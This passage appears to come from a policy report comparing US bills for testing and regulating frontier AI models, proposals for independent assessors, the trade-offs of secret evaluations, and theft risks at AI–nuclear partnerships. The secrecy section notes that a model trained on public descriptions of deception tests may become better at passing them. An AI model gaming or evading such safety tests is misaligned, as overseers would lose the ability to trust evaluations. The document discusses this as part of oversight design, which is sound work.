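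Legisletter's *S. 2938* page lists no action on the bill since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a member of that committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Her support might be enough to get the bill a hearing unless opposition from the AI industry stops it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

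### Bills that would put a regulator in Commerce

By 2026, most of the attention in Congress had moved to the Commerce Department. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would give Commerce's CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. DOE would have a smaller role. FedScoop reported that it would have to establish a testbed programme with NIST and the National Science Foundation.

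Obernolte and Trahan followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925, proposed on July 23. Under the bill, the government would license private verifiers to check companies' safety work, and the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend a dangerous model, even one used only inside the company. A post on LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, criticized the bill for doing little to set up the office that would have to carry out these duties.

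Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues compared the new version with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor. All three proposals would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

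The SAFE AI Act would make the most use of public employees. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and the government could be several generations of models behind by then.

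| Proposal | Who would test | Could the government stop a release? | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4664 | DOE and its laboratories | No | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| S. 2938 | DOE | Only if the developer refused to take part | Apparently still in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Yes | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Yes, every release would need approval | Announced December 3 |
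| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft |

None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A Commerce regulator would still need the laboratories to test AI models for nuclear risks, which only they can do, but it could build or hire its own team to test for hacking and biology risks. The late-2026 bills therefore give the laboratories less reason to expect money for alignment or interpretability research.

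### Research centers as outside assessors

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu suggests a way to use public research centers without waiting for Congress. Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. If the NSA makes a mistake, nobody outside the agency has the authority or information to catch it.

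Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint FFRDCs as third-party assessors. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and are not funded by the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product before officials authorise it.

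The proposal names four centers:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

None of the four belongs to DOE, which makes sense for an order about hacking because all four have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved. The same reasoning would support using DOE's own FFRDCs for nuclear risks.

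Liu shows that these centers are independent of AI companies, but the stated problem is the NSA's power. The centers depend on their government sponsors for most of their work, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center. An assessor may find it hard to contradict its main customer. MITRE or Lincoln Laboratory would be somewhat more independent of the NSA, and an assessor that also reported to Congress would be more independent still.

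Another reviewer would also take up part of the 30 days the government has with a model. Liu considers the extra time and cost manageable. No agency appears to have adopted the proposal.

### Secrecy and public checking

Tests of nuclear knowledge have to be secret, and there are reasons to keep some others secret too. Generous and colleagues point out that AI companies train models on public text, which includes descriptions of how people detect malicious AI. They compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. A model trained on a description of a deception test may be better at passing it.

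Secrecy also hides mistakes. Anthropic published enough about its nuclear classifier for outsiders to work out how little evidence supported the claim of no false alarms. They couldn't have done so if it had published only the conclusion. *Project Genesis at LLNL*, by the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a network of groups that monitor the nuclear weapons complex, describes AI at Livermore as the "next oversight gap".

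One compromise is to have a second group with security clearances repeat the work. S. 2938 calls for classified third-party assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. In a blind evaluation, the testers do not know whose model they are testing, so they cannot favour a company that their laboratory works with.

Two teams could also give the public a rough idea of how thorough the testing was, without revealing secrets. Suppose one team finds 10 dangerous answers, the other finds 8, and 4 are the same. The second team has found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If its 8 are also 40% of all dangerous answers, the total is about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations they cannot count directly.

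The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to find the same easy problems, which is likely if they trained at the same laboratory. But Congress would learn more from even a low estimate than from a statement that experts had tested the model.

### Theft and espionage

Bringing AI companies and weapons laboratories together also creates targets for spies. The classified networks are not connected to the internet, though they can still be attacked. CSIS is more concerned about the surrounding systems used to train AI, prepare data and work with partners, which are often less restricted. An intruder looking there for a company's secrets might also learn something about nuclear work.

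Each new partner gives attackers another way in, because someone who cannot break into Los Alamos may be able to break into a company that holds some of the same data. CSIS gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and hijacked cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

The partnerships may also deter theft. CSIS suggests that adversaries would have to consider that the United States could mistake an attempt to steal a chatbot's parameters for an attack on its nuclear forces, and respond much more severely. But this deterrence depends on the same possible mistake that makes escalation dangerous. It also would not deter a thief who does not realise that a company's server is connected with nuclear work.

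CSIS recommends renewing the law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks, treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, and checking the identity of everyone who uses the American Science Cloud. It also recommends keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories. These measures would reduce the risk of a break-in more than the risk that someone misinterprets one.

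S. 2938 would create another risk, because DOE could end up with copies of several companies' parameters. If it kept them in one place, a single break-in could expose them all. The added risk to any one company could still be small. If, hypothetically, a company had a 5% chance of losing its parameters to thieves in a given year and DOE's copy had a 1% chance, the company's total risk would be about 6%. Separate systems for each company, like the separate teams at Idaho, would reduce the danger of one break-in exposing every model.

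The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could avoid making a second copy of a model by testing it where it is already kept. That would suit tests of hacking or deception but not most tests of nuclear risk, because an ordinary company office cannot hold Restricted Data. For those tests, either the model has to move to a secure government site or the company has to build a secure site of its own.
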